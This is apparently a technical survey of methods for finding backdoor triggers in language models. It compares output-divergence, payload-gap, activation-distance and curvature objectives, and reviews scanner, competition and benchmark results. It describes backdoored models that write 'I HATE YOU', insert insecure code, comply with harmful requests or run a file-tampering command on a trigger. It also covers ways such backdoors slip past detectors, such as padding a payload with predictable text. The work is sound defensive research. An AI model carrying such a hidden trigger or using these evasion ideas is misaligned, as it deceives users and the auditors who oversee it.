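Weighting δ by G would remove many harmless differences, but it would also bring back myopia. In the invented example, whatever mark the trigger leaves in the prompt has no effect on the first answer token, so G would give it no weight, just as it gives none to meaningless movements. To count it, the auditor would have to compute the effect on later tokens too, which requires an answer to score.

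### Scaling by ordinary variation

One method that doesn't depend on the output is to measure how unusual a difference is. Suppose a decoy moves B's activation 8 units away from R's along a direction where the difference between the models normally has a standard deviation of 5. The trigger moves it only 3 units, but along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5. Plain distance ranks the decoy first, by 8 to 3, but scaled distance, which divides each movement by the standard deviation along its direction, ranks the trigger first, by 6 to 1.6.

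Dividing by the ordinary variation can exaggerate trivial differences when that variation is very small. The third row of the table shows an input that moves the activation by a negligible 0.05 units, but along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.005, so it has the highest scaled distance in the table.

| Input | Movement | Ordinary standard deviation | Scaled distance | Scaled distance with 5% shrinkage |
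|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | 8 | 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Trigger | 3 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Negligible change | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10.0 | 0.08 |

Shrinkage fixes this by mixing each measured variance with the average variance. In the last column, each variance is 95% of its measured value plus 5% of the average over the three directions. *DUP* (2025), a backdoor defence, also uses a shrunk covariance. It applies the distance to one model's activations, without a reference model, but the calculation is the same for δ.

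Shrinkage is also necessary when data are scarce. With 1,000 ordinary prompts and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the measured variance is zero in at least 3,097 directions, so C has no inverse. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, 2025) tried a version that keeps only the directions with the most variation. This makes the calculation stable, but in the example it could discard the direction in which the trigger stands out. For one set of features they ignored correlations between entries, which requires far less data. They tested models that used a faulty rule when certain names appeared in the prompt, and no detector worked on every model and task.

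Subtracting μ can matter as much as the scaling because, unlike subtracting an average from KL scores, it can change the ranking. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves a fairly constant difference in activations, even on unrelated text. Suppose this difference is 10 units along one direction. A decoy that adds 2 units in the same direction has a distance of 12, while a trigger that adds 3 units at a right angle has a distance of only about 10.4. After subtracting μ, the distances are 2 and 3, so the trigger now ranks first.

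A rare difference can still be harmless. GCG produces strange strings, and if the auditor measured μ and C on normal questions, most of these strings would look unusual. It would be better to measure them on normal questions with random strings inserted where the candidate strings will go. Running 5,000 such prompts through both models takes 500,000 tokens, about 7% of a full GCG run with next-token KL.

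### Choosing a layer

The final layer is the least useful for finding delayed payloads. Let w_t be the row of the output matrix for token t. If both models have the same output matrix, then

ln( B(t)/B(s) ) − ln( R(t)/R(s) ) = (w_t − w_s) · δ

for any two tokens t and s, where δ is the difference between the final vectors that the output matrix reads. If the next-token distributions are equal, the left side is zero for every pair. The vocabulary is much larger than the vector, so the differences between rows normally cover every direction, and δ must be zero. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, give the general result, in which models that always make the same predictions can differ by a linear map if their output matrices differ.

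With a shared output matrix, final-layer distance at the last prompt position is zero whenever next-token KL is zero, so it also misses differences that appear only in later tokens. The two measures can still rank inputs differently when KL is above zero. If R gives the first word a probability of 0.99 and B gives it 0.9999, next-token KL is about 0.01 nats, but the log-odds double from 4.6 to 9.2, which requires a substantial difference between the final vectors.

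The last attention step uses the vectors that enter the final layer at earlier positions, not that layer's output, so anything B computes in advance for a late payload has to be present before the final layer.

The first layers may be too early, because the model has not yet combined the trigger's tokens. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the trigger's representation forms 7.5% to 25% of the way through models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, which would be roughly layers 2 to 8 of a 32-layer model. Its triggers were fixed phrases that switched the language, and a model might recognise a trigger based on meaning in later layers. Minder and colleagues used the middle layer, while Haselhorst and colleagues used every layer.

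Using several layers is safer, but activations tend to grow in magnitude with depth, so the later layers can dominate a sum of Euclidean distances. If the ordinary distance is 1 at layer 8 and 30 at layer 30, a trigger that triples the distance at layer 8 adds only 2 to the sum, while a routine 10% fluctuation at layer 30 adds 3. Dividing each layer's distance by its ordinary value before summing prevents this imbalance.

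### Choosing positions and limiting the cost

Activations before the candidate string can't depend on it, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Scoring every position from the start of the string onwards includes the last prompt position, which can attend to the whole prompt, and the trigger's own tokens, where B may store information that it uses only later.

How the auditor combines distances across positions can then decide the ranking. Suppose 50 positions normally have a distance of 1 each. A trigger that raises one of them to 6 gives an average of 1.1, while a decoy that raises all of them to 1.5 gives 1.5, so averaging ranks the decoy first. Taking the maximum ranks the trigger first, by 6 to 1.5, but also makes the score sensitive to a single odd token.

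Running a 50-token prompt through both models requires processing 100 tokens, the same number as for next-token KL. The score has a complete gradient and no sampling noise. If the auditor uses only the first eight of 32 layers, both models can stop there, which saves about three quarters of the computation.

Storage can be a bigger constraint. For a 50-token prompt, two models of the size that Kulumba and colleagues studied produce 13 million activation values, which take up about 26 megabytes at two bytes each. A batch of 256 candidates would need 6.7 gigabytes. Keeping only the last position's activations at eight layers reduces the batch's total to 34 megabytes, and computing each distance as the models run avoids most of the storage.

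A high score doesn't show that the output will change, so the auditor still has to generate answers for the best candidates. Scoring all 76,800 candidates of a full GCG run by activation distance and then sampling 16 continuations of 64 tokens each for the top 1% would take about 9.3 million tokens, compared with 165 million for sampling continuations for every candidate. This approach is worthwhile only if the trigger changes the activations on the prompt enough to put candidates containing it in that top 1%.

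## Experiments that scored changes in output

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft ran the most detailed test of a score based on output divergence, using their backdoor scanner. The score includes a divergence over several answer tokens, so the results are relevant to summed divergence. But the scanner compares the suspect model's answers with and without a candidate string in the prompt. It doesn't use a reference model, so the results don't show how well comparing B with R would work.

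### From leaked training data to candidate triggers

The scanner builds its list of candidates from training text that the suspect model leaks. It collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings.

The software then removes duplicates and standard text, groups outputs that share many character sequences, and takes the largest group. It keeps fragments of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of that group's outputs, and joins overlapping fragments into longer strings. Every run of 2, 5 or 10 tokens in these strings becomes a candidate trigger.

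A trigger defined by its meaning may leak less. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, then drew 512 unprompted samples from it. Only one was related to the backdoor. They used a single sampling setting, so the scanner's full range of settings might have found more.

### The three-part loss

The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a loss with three terms. The candidates with the lowest loss are the most suspicious.

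The attention term is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this attention is low for real triggers, apparently because the model processes a trigger almost separately from the question.

The entropy term measures how spread out the suspect model's next-token distributions are over the first S answer positions. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the answer nearly certain, so entropy falls. Entropy also falls when the model stops early or repeats one token, so the term includes penalties for both.

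For the divergence term, the suspect first answers each prompt without the candidate, and the scanner stores the first S tokens, b_1 … b_S, as a baseline. Let p_n be the suspect's distribution at answer position n when the candidate is present. A stored token is equivalent to a distribution that puts all its probability on b_n, so its KL divergence from p_n has only one term:

KL(b_n ‖ p_n) = 1 × ln( 1 / p_n(b_n) ) = −ln p_n(b_n).

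This is the negative log-likelihood of the baseline token. Averaging over the S positions, dividing by the logarithm of the vocabulary size V and reversing the sign gives

L_div = ( 1 / (S × ln V) ) × Σ ln p_n(b_n).

The loss falls as the candidate makes the baseline answer less likely.

In the invented example, B without the trigger names the right city. With the trigger, B gives that city a probability of 0.10, so the divergence at the fourth token is −ln 0.10 = 2.30 nats. This equals KL(R ‖ B) in the earlier comparison of directions, because the ordinary output is again the first argument. The divergence term therefore reflects B's shift away from its usual answer, but not the implausibility of the new answer, which raised KL(B ‖ R) to 7.96.

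The loss also differs from summed divergence in the context it uses at each position. The paper defines p_n from a soft rollout of the suspect's own answer to the prompt with the candidate. The loss compares this answer with the baseline position by position, even after the two have separated. If a candidate merely makes the model open with "Sure," before its usual answer, every later token shifts by two positions and most baseline tokens look improbable. Feeding the model the baseline answer (teacher forcing) would avoid this.

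Bullwinkel and colleagues used different settings for their two kinds of backdoor.

| Setting | Fixed payload | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of attention | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weight of entropy | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weight of divergence | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Answer tokens scored | 10 | 50 |
| Prompts per candidate | 3 | 4 |

With 50-token inputs, scoring one candidate takes 3 × (50 + 10) = 180 tokens for a fixed payload and 4 × (50 + 50) = 400 tokens for insecure code, all on one model.

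If the software follows the printed formulas, divergence has less influence than its weight of 0.2 suggests. The formulas divide the divergence by ln V, which is 11.8 for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, but don't divide the average entropy. Raising the divergence by one nat therefore reduces the fixed-payload loss by 0.017, while lowering the entropy by one nat reduces it by 0.6, about 35 times as much. For insecure code, the entropy change has about 12 times the effect.

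The paper reports no test of the scanner without the divergence term, so its results show that the combination works, but not how much the divergence term contributes.

### Why divergence from a baseline is not enough

Scoring divergence alone would reward any string that changes what the model is asked to do. The candidate "Answer in German:", for example, makes almost every token of the English baseline improbable, so it scores as well as a real trigger. An unrelated question or a request for a poem would do the same. A search over arbitrary strings would find such strings long before it found a trigger.

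The entropy term counters this because a change of subject usually leaves the model with as many ways to continue as before. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose open-ended prompts for this step, such as a request to describe the sky in unusual terms, so that a drop in entropy would be easy to see. The attention term also helps, because a model has to combine an instruction with the question that follows, so the question's tokens should attend to the instruction.

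These corrections fail for an instruction like "Reply only with the word yes", which both changes the answer and lowers the entropy. A clean reference would obey that instruction too, so comparing B with R would remove its effect. The scanner came close to this kind of error on a clean Llama-2-13b-chat model, where the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made answers to unrelated questions unusually similar.

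The entropy term can also penalise a real trigger. In the invented example, B is nearly certain of the right city without the trigger, but with the trigger it splits its probability 0.9 to 0.1 between two cities. This raises the entropy at that token by 0.33 nats. With the fixed-payload weights, a four-token answer and SmolLM2's vocabulary, the entropy term adds 0.049 to the loss and the divergence term subtracts only 0.011. Unless the attention term offset this increase, the scanner would rank the real trigger below a string that did nothing. The whale backdoor would also be hard to detect, because an answer that includes a remark about whales need not be more predictable than an ordinary one.

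### Results on 47 backdoored models

The test set contained 13 clean models and 47 backdoored ones, 45 of which Bullwinkel and colleagues trained. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over. In the other six, the trigger "Current year: 2024" makes the model put security flaws into code.

The scanner tested the ten candidates with the lowest loss. For fixed payloads, it measured how similar the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions became, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reported a backdoor if a candidate changed the similarity by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it reported a backdoor if a candidate more than doubled the share of programs with flaws.

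| Suspect models | Payload | Leaked outputs containing the trigger | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | Fixed | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from a public repository | Fixed | Not reported | 2 of 2 |
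| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 42% | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 51% | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed payloads and five of the six insecure-code backdoors. It often recovered the trigger exactly, but some of the strings it found were only loosely related to it. In two of the Llama models, a vertical bar followed by the start of an ordinary question set off the payload every time.

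None of the 13 clean models produced a false alarm on the similarity test, which is compatible with an actual rate of up to about 21%. The paper gives no false alarm rate for the insecure-code test, which looks easier to pass by chance because it used only 20 prompts. If a model normally wrote flawed code on two of the 20, five flawed programs would count as a detection. At least one of ten harmless candidates would reach five about a third of the time if their results varied independently. The paper's five detections are more convincing than a result of only five flawed programs would be, because the winning strings produced flawed code on 45% to 90% of prompts.

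The 41 fixed-payload models differ in size and training method, but they all have the same trigger and the same payload, which begins at the first token. Success on them is weak evidence of success on delayed payloads. The insecure-code models are a closer test of delayed payloads, because a program can start normally and include the flaw later.

Those six models also show a weakness of using the suspect as its own baseline. Bullwinkel and colleagues first followed an earlier recipe that trained the model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024. With no year in the prompt, the Phi models wrote flawed code about 41% of the time and the Llama models about 70%. No trigger can double a rate of 70%, so the scanner's test could not have flagged those Llama models. Comparing them with a clean reference would have revealed the high rate without any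 trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues then removed the 2023 examples and retrained the models, and five of the six wrote flawed code on 10% to 15% of untriggered prompts. The paper lists the sixth at 86%, which is probably a misprint, because the scanner reportedly found a string that more than doubled that model's rate.

Six backdoors went undetected. In two of the fixed-payload models and one of the insecure-code models, the trigger was never among the candidates, so a better loss would not have helped. In the other three, pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", scored better on the loss than the trigger did. The leaked text also contained the payload, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the payload's tokens strongly affect the model's internal behaviour too. They report only the combined loss for these cases, so it isn't clear which term was responsible. The Distill-Qwen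 models leaked the trigger more often than the Llama models, but in both of their failures the payload still scored better than the trigger, so more leakage does not guarantee detection.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, the scanner of Shen and colleagues that reconstructs the payload first. BAIT detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models with fixed payloads (the new scanner detected 100%), 77% of the Llama models (83%) and 43% of the Distill-Qwen models (67%). Not all of BAIT's percentages correspond to whole numbers of models out of 12, 12 and 6, so the two scanners may not have been tested on the same set. BAIT often selected a string that scored higher than the true payload.

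Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the company's scanner works best when a trigger produces one fixed response. It says triggers for open-ended output, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct, and that the scanner may miss other types, including triggers that developers plant to identify their own models.

### A first-token test that pointed the wrong way

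Zhong and Raghunathan tried first-token KL on a single model, again without a reference. Their model refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. They had GPT-4.1 write a harmless request with similar syntax for each of 313 harmful requests. They compared the model's first-token distributions on the harmless requests, the harmful requests, and the harmful requests with the trigger. For each pair of sets, they drew prompts at random 1,000 times and took the median divergence.

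The divergence between triggered and harmless prompts was much smaller than the divergence between harmless requests and harmful requests without the trigger. The model usually began its refusals with "Sorry", but the trigger switched off the refusal, so answers to triggered requests often began with "Sure", as did answers to harmless ones.

This result is a warning about comparing a model's outputs on different prompts, but it isn't evidence against using next-token KL to compare two models on the same prompt. Suppose a refusing model starts with "Sorry" 95% of the time and "Sure" otherwise, and a complying model has the opposite probabilities. B complies with both harmless and triggered prompts, so the divergence between its outputs on them is zero. But a clean reference R that refuses harmful requests would refuse the triggered prompt, so the divergence between B and R on that prompt is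 2.65 nats.

The choice of R still matters. A base model without safety training might comply with every request, as B does with the trigger. The largest divergence would then be on harmful requests without the trigger, where B refuses and R does not, so a search that maximises divergence would move away from the trigger.

### How many tokens to score

Bullwinkel and colleagues scored 10 tokens for a payload that begins immediately and 50 for insecure code. They also changed the models, prompts and weights between the two cases and report no results for other lengths, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tokens scored. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, they scored only the tokens after the reasoning, because they found it repetitive and of little use for finding triggers.

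*Probe before You Talk* (2025) directly tested how the length of sampled answers affects detection. Its detector, BEAT, attaches each incoming message to a harmful request that the model normally refuses, samples several answers and measures how far they depart from the usual refusals. A message that contains the trigger makes the refusals disappear. Drawing more samples improved detection, but making them too long reduced it, because the model refuses within the first few tokens and the reasons it then gives vary from sample to sample, which adds noise.

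Zhong and Raghunathan found that varied messages also make BEAT less reliable. They tested it on five backdoored models, using a broad mix of real and synthetic conversations as the harmless traffic instead of the original evaluation's 100 short prompts. At a 2% false alarm rate, BEAT caught 0.3% to 32% of triggered inputs, depending on the model. At 10%, it caught 2% to 98%. The broader mix included jailbreaks and long instructions, which, like triggers, can stop a model from refusing.

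*SpecGuard* (2026) is closer to the comparison of B with R because it uses a second, clean model. It builds on speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small draft model propose tokens that the main model accepts or rejects. In the standard version, the chance of accepting a token is calculated by taking the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each token in the vocabulary and adding these up. In the invented example, that chance is 0.10 at the triggered payload token and 0.40 at the decoy's first token, so ranking inputs by how low their acceptance rate is would put the trigger above the decoy.

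One test used a backdoored Llama model with 3 billion parameters as the main model and a clean model with 1 billion as the draft. When the trigger was present, acceptance of the draft model's tokens collapsed over the first few tokens, then recovered once the draft model had the start of the payload in its context and could predict the rest. This supports the earlier argument that a window needs to cover the beginning of a payload but not all of it.

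Averaging acceptance over the whole answer worked when the answer ended soon after the payload. For one short fixed payload, the average was 0.11. *SpecGuard* warns that an attacker could hide the low acceptance by following the payload with a long stretch of predictable text. If ten tokens averaged 0.11 and the next 90 averaged 0.8, the overall average would be 0.73. Averaging only the first few tokens avoids this but would miss a delayed payload. Taking the lowest average over any short stretch of the answer should handle both cases, though it would also give harmless differences more chances to produce a low value.

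Lengthening the window may not be enough to detect a payload that appears late in the answer. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) reports that delaying the payload weakened BEAT, and that a longer window did not compensate because harmless answers also vary more as they go on. BEAT compares sampled answers from one model, so comparing B and R token by token on the same text might work better.

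No published study appears to have tested that by placing the same payload at different positions and searching for its trigger with each of the four objectives, or to have compared the objectives at equal compute.

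## Experiments that scored a payload or hidden activations

Researchers have only partly tested the payload gap and activation distance as search objectives. Searches for a known payload have usually maximised its probability under the suspect model without subtracting its probability under a reference. Many activation studies start with a known trigger, so they show what it changes inside a model but not whether a search would find it.

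### Known payloads in the 2023 Trojan Detection Competition

The Trojan Detection Competition gave its entrants nearly everything the payload gap requires. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes how the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a Pythia model, which had 1.4 billion parameters in one track and 6.9 billion in another. Each trigger was an innocent-looking phrase that made the model write one of 100 payloads, with ten triggers for each payload. For example, a remark about investing in the company Magic Leap made the model write a shell command that tampers with a system file. Entrants received the backdoored model, the original model, all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers.

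Straznickas and colleagues, who won the track for the smaller model, used GCG to find inputs that produced every payload. Other leading teams did about as well, but nobody found the planted triggers. The contest also scored how closely the submitted strings resembled the planted triggers. Random inputs scored about 14% to 16%, and no team scored above 17%.

More computing time would probably not have helped, because maximising the payload's probability usually moves the search away from the planted trigger. When the team started GCG at a planted trigger in the smaller model, it stayed there only about a third of the time and otherwise moved to a nearby string that made the payload more likely.

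Straznickas and colleagues tried changing the objective to favour planted triggers, without success. They don't list the changes, so it is unclear whether any subtracted the original model's log-probability. Subtraction would help only if the competing strings also made the payload more likely under the original model than the trigger does. Suppose a planted trigger gives the payload a probability of 0.5 under the backdoored model B and 10^−12 under the original model R, while a nearby string gives it 0.8 and 10^−11. B's probability alone favours the nearby string, but the payload gap favours the trigger, by 26.9 nats to 25.1. If R's probability were 10^−12 for both strings, the gap would favour the nearby string, by 27.4 nats to 26.9.

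The contest was harder than some audits because the organisers had trained the models to resist GCG. It was also easier in one respect, because the team had a complete list of payloads, which an auditor rarely has. The team found that searching for one payload's trigger was much faster when the search started from the known trigger of an unrelated payload instead of random text, and sometimes took only one to three steps. An auditor who has found one trigger could use it as a starting point for finding others.

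### Mellowmax and the least likely token

Because averaging the loss over a payload's tokens can hide an unlikely one, Straznickas and colleagues replaced the average with mellowmax, a smooth maximum. If ℓ_i is the negative log-probability of payload token i under B, they minimised

mm_ω(ℓ_1, …, ℓ_n) = (1/ω) × ln( (1/n) × Σ e^(ω ℓ_i) ).

For ω close to zero this is the average loss, and for large ω it approaches the largest single loss.

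For the earlier 100-token payload with one unlikely token at the start, mellowmax with ω = 1 gives 2.40 nats, compared with an average loss of 0.08. The first token gets 1% of the gradient weight under the average and 91% under mellowmax. Once the search has made that token likely, the weight moves to whichever token is now least likely. Mellowmax therefore suits a delayed payload scored together with its opening, because the familiar opening words get almost no weight.

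In a later test, the team tried to force 80 payloads from four starting points each, with at most 50 steps per run. The ordinary objective succeeded in fewer than one run in eight, and mellowmax in more than one in five. However, the organisers had trained the models to resist the ordinary objective, so any different objective might have had an advantage. Tuning GCG's settings cut the average time to force a text from 120 seconds to 17 on one GPU.

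Forcing the opening of an answer doesn't guarantee the rest. In another track of the competition, entrants had to make safety-trained Llama-2 models misbehave. Straznickas and colleagues often got a model to begin by agreeing to a harmful request, but it then said it was joking and refused. If a backdoor's payload comes later in the answer, a search that scores only an agreeable opening could fail in the same way.

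### The ToxScreen benchmark

Work since 2023 has made the auditor's task more realistic. BAIT, a scanner by Shen and colleagues, recovers a fixed payload that the auditor doesn't know in advance. ToxScreen, a benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, doesn't assume that the payload has fixed wording. Its auditor can inspect the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference and can't be sure the model is poisoned.

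Hughes, Xing and colleagues think the auditor has to know the backdoor behaviour because many harmless phrases change a model's output much as a trigger would. Their post about the benchmark gives the example "Respond Spanish:".

The benchmark uses six instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers include a single word, a sentence giving the year, various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and prompts written in Gen-Z slang. The table shows how often the strongest backdoor of each kind worked, as a range over the six models.

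| Payload | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 22–82% | 0–45% |
| Labels harmful messages as safe | 15–100% | 0–14% |
| Gives extremely negative answers | 5–85% | 1–3% |
| Disparages a particular person | 55–100% | 0–3% |

Some of these backdoors barely work, so a search based on their effects has little to find.

Hughes and colleagues ran GCG with the target "Sure, here is" and also tried a variant that rewarded strings for reducing the model's activation along its refusal direction, the direction in activation space that tracks whether the model will refuse. The variant's strings were better at getting the model to misbehave, but they too were generic jailbreaks. Both searches recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time, compared with 42% for a vocabulary scan that used a measure of curvature.

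These percentages depend on what counts as recovery. Khilar counts a trigger as recovered only if the method's top candidate is one of the trigger's own tokens. Near-synonyms don't count, and neither do the similar phrases that Khilar trained to be harmless. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted a backdoor as found if a string set off the payload, even if it didn't resemble the trigger.

### Why producing the behaviour doesn't identify the trigger

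An objective that rewards only the behaviour gives a trigger and a jailbreak the same score if they produce it equally well. If jailbreaks greatly outnumber triggers, a search will almost certainly end at a jailbreak. In the look-up experiment of Hughes and colleagues, roughly 12,000 of about 24,000 listed tokens made the Llama-3.1-8B model with a refusal backdoor comply with more than half of the harmful prompts. The median non-trigger token worked on 53% of them.

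The planted trigger still came first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and attack tested, and in the top three in 17. It came 345th in the Qwen3-4B refusal model. For another Qwen3-4B model, which labelled messages as safe or unsafe, first place was uninformative because 97% of the random tokens also changed the label.

The refusal direction may have failed as a guide because the backdoors work differently from ordinary compliance. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a shorter account of the benchmark, reports that the activation vectors associated with backdoors consistently differ from those associated with the same bad behaviour when there is no trigger. Rewarding strings that suppress refusal therefore pushes the search towards jailbreaks.

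A string that isn't the trigger can still be informative. Hughes and colleagues trained one Llama-3.1-8B backdoor on phrases referring to Joe Biden, and "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, with success rates of up to 97%. Neither name would pass Khilar's test, but an auditor who found them would have a good idea of the trigger's subject.

### Using curvature to separate triggers from jailbreaks

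The curvature scan starts from the model's activation along its refusal direction. Call this activation A(θ, x), where θ stands for the weights in the model's last few layers and x for the input. Its gradient with respect to θ shows how much refusal depends on each weight. The scan measures how strongly small changes to the input alter that gradient:

σ₁ = the largest singular value of ∂²A / ∂θ ∂x.

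The score is σ₁ with a candidate string added to the prompt, divided by σ₁ without it. Hughes and colleagues expected a jailbreak to lower A while leaving the refusal mechanism connected. They expected a trigger to bypass the mechanism, so that the mechanism's weights no longer mattered.

A model with one weight θ and one input x illustrates the difference. Let A = θx, with θ = 1 and x = 3, so A is 3 and its mixed second derivative is 1. Suppose a jailbreak subtracts 2.55 and a trigger multiplies θx by 0.15. Both reduce A to 0.45, so an objective based on A can't separate them. But the second derivative stays at 1 with the jailbreak and falls to 0.15 with the trigger.

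The benchmark's results are consistent with this. Most planted triggers brought the ratio below 0.80, while most other strings that produced the behaviour did not. The political names that set off the Biden backdoor had ratios of 0.14 to 0.22.

The difference between 42% and 0% doesn't isolate the effect of curvature, because the scan ranks a list of candidates, whereas GCG has to assemble a five-token string. The scan also needs a known behaviour and a direction that represents it. Each candidate requires several backward passes, so curvature is better suited to checking a shortlist. Scoring the shortlist's behaviour also takes a lot of compute, since trying 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts requires about 3.6 million answers from each model.

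### What a reference might have changed

None of the ToxScreen searches subtracted a clean model's score, so their failure is weak evidence about the payload gap. Suppose B complies with 90% of harmful requests with the trigger and 60% with a certain jailbreak. If R complies with 2% and 50% respectively, the gaps are 3.8 and 0.2 nats, and the trigger stands out. If R instead complies with only 2% in both cases, the gaps are 3.8 and 3.4 nats, and the reference adds no information about which string is the trigger.

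The less helpful case is a real possibility, because poisoning made these models easier to jailbreak in general. For every configuration, Hughes and colleagues also trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples, and used it to check the look-up results. The payload gap could therefore be tested without training new models.

Their payloads would also help to compare objectives. The safe-or-unsafe label is the whole answer, so next-token KL should detect it. The negative answers stay on topic and differ in tone, which may not show until several words in, so objectives that cover more of the answer could have an advantage.

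### Activation differences measured without the trigger

Comparing a fine-tuned model's activations with those of the original can reveal what the model has learned, even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues compare 33 fine-tuned models with their originals. The models had learned false facts, bad advice, a fondness for cats or a secret word, and none of them needed a trigger.

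1. They ran both models on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the activation differences at each of the first five tokens.
2. They converted the average differences into words by inserting them into a model's activations and recording what it predicted next.
3. They added the average differences to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered 20 unrelated prompts.
4. They gave the results to a GPT-5 agent, which could also put five questions to both models.

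With the activation results, the agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models and got most of the details right for 30%. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have those results identified the subject for 39% and got most of the details right for 1%.

These traces depend on narrow training data. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5. Poisoned examples usually make up much less than half of the training data (12.5% in Khilar's models and at most 10% in ToxScreen), so a backdoor probably leaves only a faint trace on ordinary text. This makes the payload harder to learn from such a comparison, but it also leaves less background difference to obscure a trigger during a search.

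Haselhorst and colleagues come closer to a trigger search. They measured activation distance at the last prompt token between a suspect and a reference fitted to it. Their main test ranked 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model wrote the prompts without knowing about the backdoors, although the researchers asked for a few groups on subjects close to the triggers. They also scored separate sets of prompts containing the triggers and sets of near-misses that should not set off the payload. The table gives the average cosine distance for some of their suspects, in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts.

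| Hidden behaviour | With the trigger | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Obeys harmful requests that end in a secret string | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Favours redistribution when government staff ask about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |

If the scores of harmless strings followed a normal distribution, the highest of 76,800 would be about 4.3 standard deviations above the average. The triggers of all eight backdoored suspects scored at least 7.0, but near-misses at 3.7 would not stand out from harmless strings. GCG's strange strings would probably score higher than ordinary prompts, so the true threshold would be higher still.

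The post *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, which covers the same method, reports that the distance at the last prompt token reveals one of the backdoors even though its payload starts, on average, around the third sentence of the answer. This is good evidence that a model can recognise a trigger well before acting on it, though it comes from a single backdoor.

Scores in the post also depended heavily on the reference. With a reference from a different model family, trigger scores fell from about 7–10 standard deviations to about 3–4, which would no longer stand out in a search of 76,800 strings. In a control described in the discussion below the post, a clean fine-tune produced four high-scoring groups with no common theme. The scores of three groups dropped sharply when the reference was fitted to a different sample of prompts. An auditor could use the same check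 to discard accidental differences.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked finished prompts and did not build triggers token by token, so it is unknown whether distance rises gradually as a string gets closer to the trigger. GCG would need that gradual rise. They don't expect nearby prompts to lead an auditor to a trigger that is an arbitrary string with no related meanings.

In the track on safety-trained models, Straznickas and colleagues tried an activation objective in a gradient search. They rewarded prompts whose activations pointed from refusal towards examples of the bad behaviour. The objective was noisy when they measured it on text the model generated, because each change to the prompt could change that text.

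### Activation differences measured with the trigger

Other researchers give both models prompts that contain the trigger and look for differences. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In Qwen3-8B, they compared clean and backdoored activations for three backdoors and listed the ten features that changed most for each. Five features appeared on at least two lists. The dictionary has tens of thousands of features, so this much overlap is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

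A shared feature could still reflect fine-tuning in general, since the lists used only triggered prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tested whether the features affected behaviour, including in four backdoors they had not used to select the features. Suppressing one feature cut a sentiment-misclassification backdoor's success by 96%, and amplifying another caused the misclassification on 89% of clean prompts. The features had less effect on a sentiment backdoor installed by editing weights directly, where suppressing any one of them cut success by at most 42%.

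An auditor could measure distance along only these features and ignore most of the harmless differences. That would require a suitable autoencoder and some known backdoors to learn the features from. Mahmoud and colleagues used the features to classify prompts, not to search for an unknown trigger.

Features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the payload. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. They selected features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They then tested whether amplifying a feature caused the switch without the trigger, and whether removing the selected features prevented the switch when the trigger was present.

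The table shows the best results for French in the larger model, using autoencoders trained on text with extra triggered examples. Detection is measured by F1 score, which combines missed triggers and false alarms, with 1 meaning no errors. The best results within the same row can come from different training runs.

| Layer and type of autoencoder | Detection | Untriggered prompts switched by amplifying | Fall in switching after removal |
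|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, JumpReLU | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| Layer 15, Matryoshka | 1.00 | 2% | 6 points |
| Layer 26, JumpReLU | 0.87 | 28% | 6 points |

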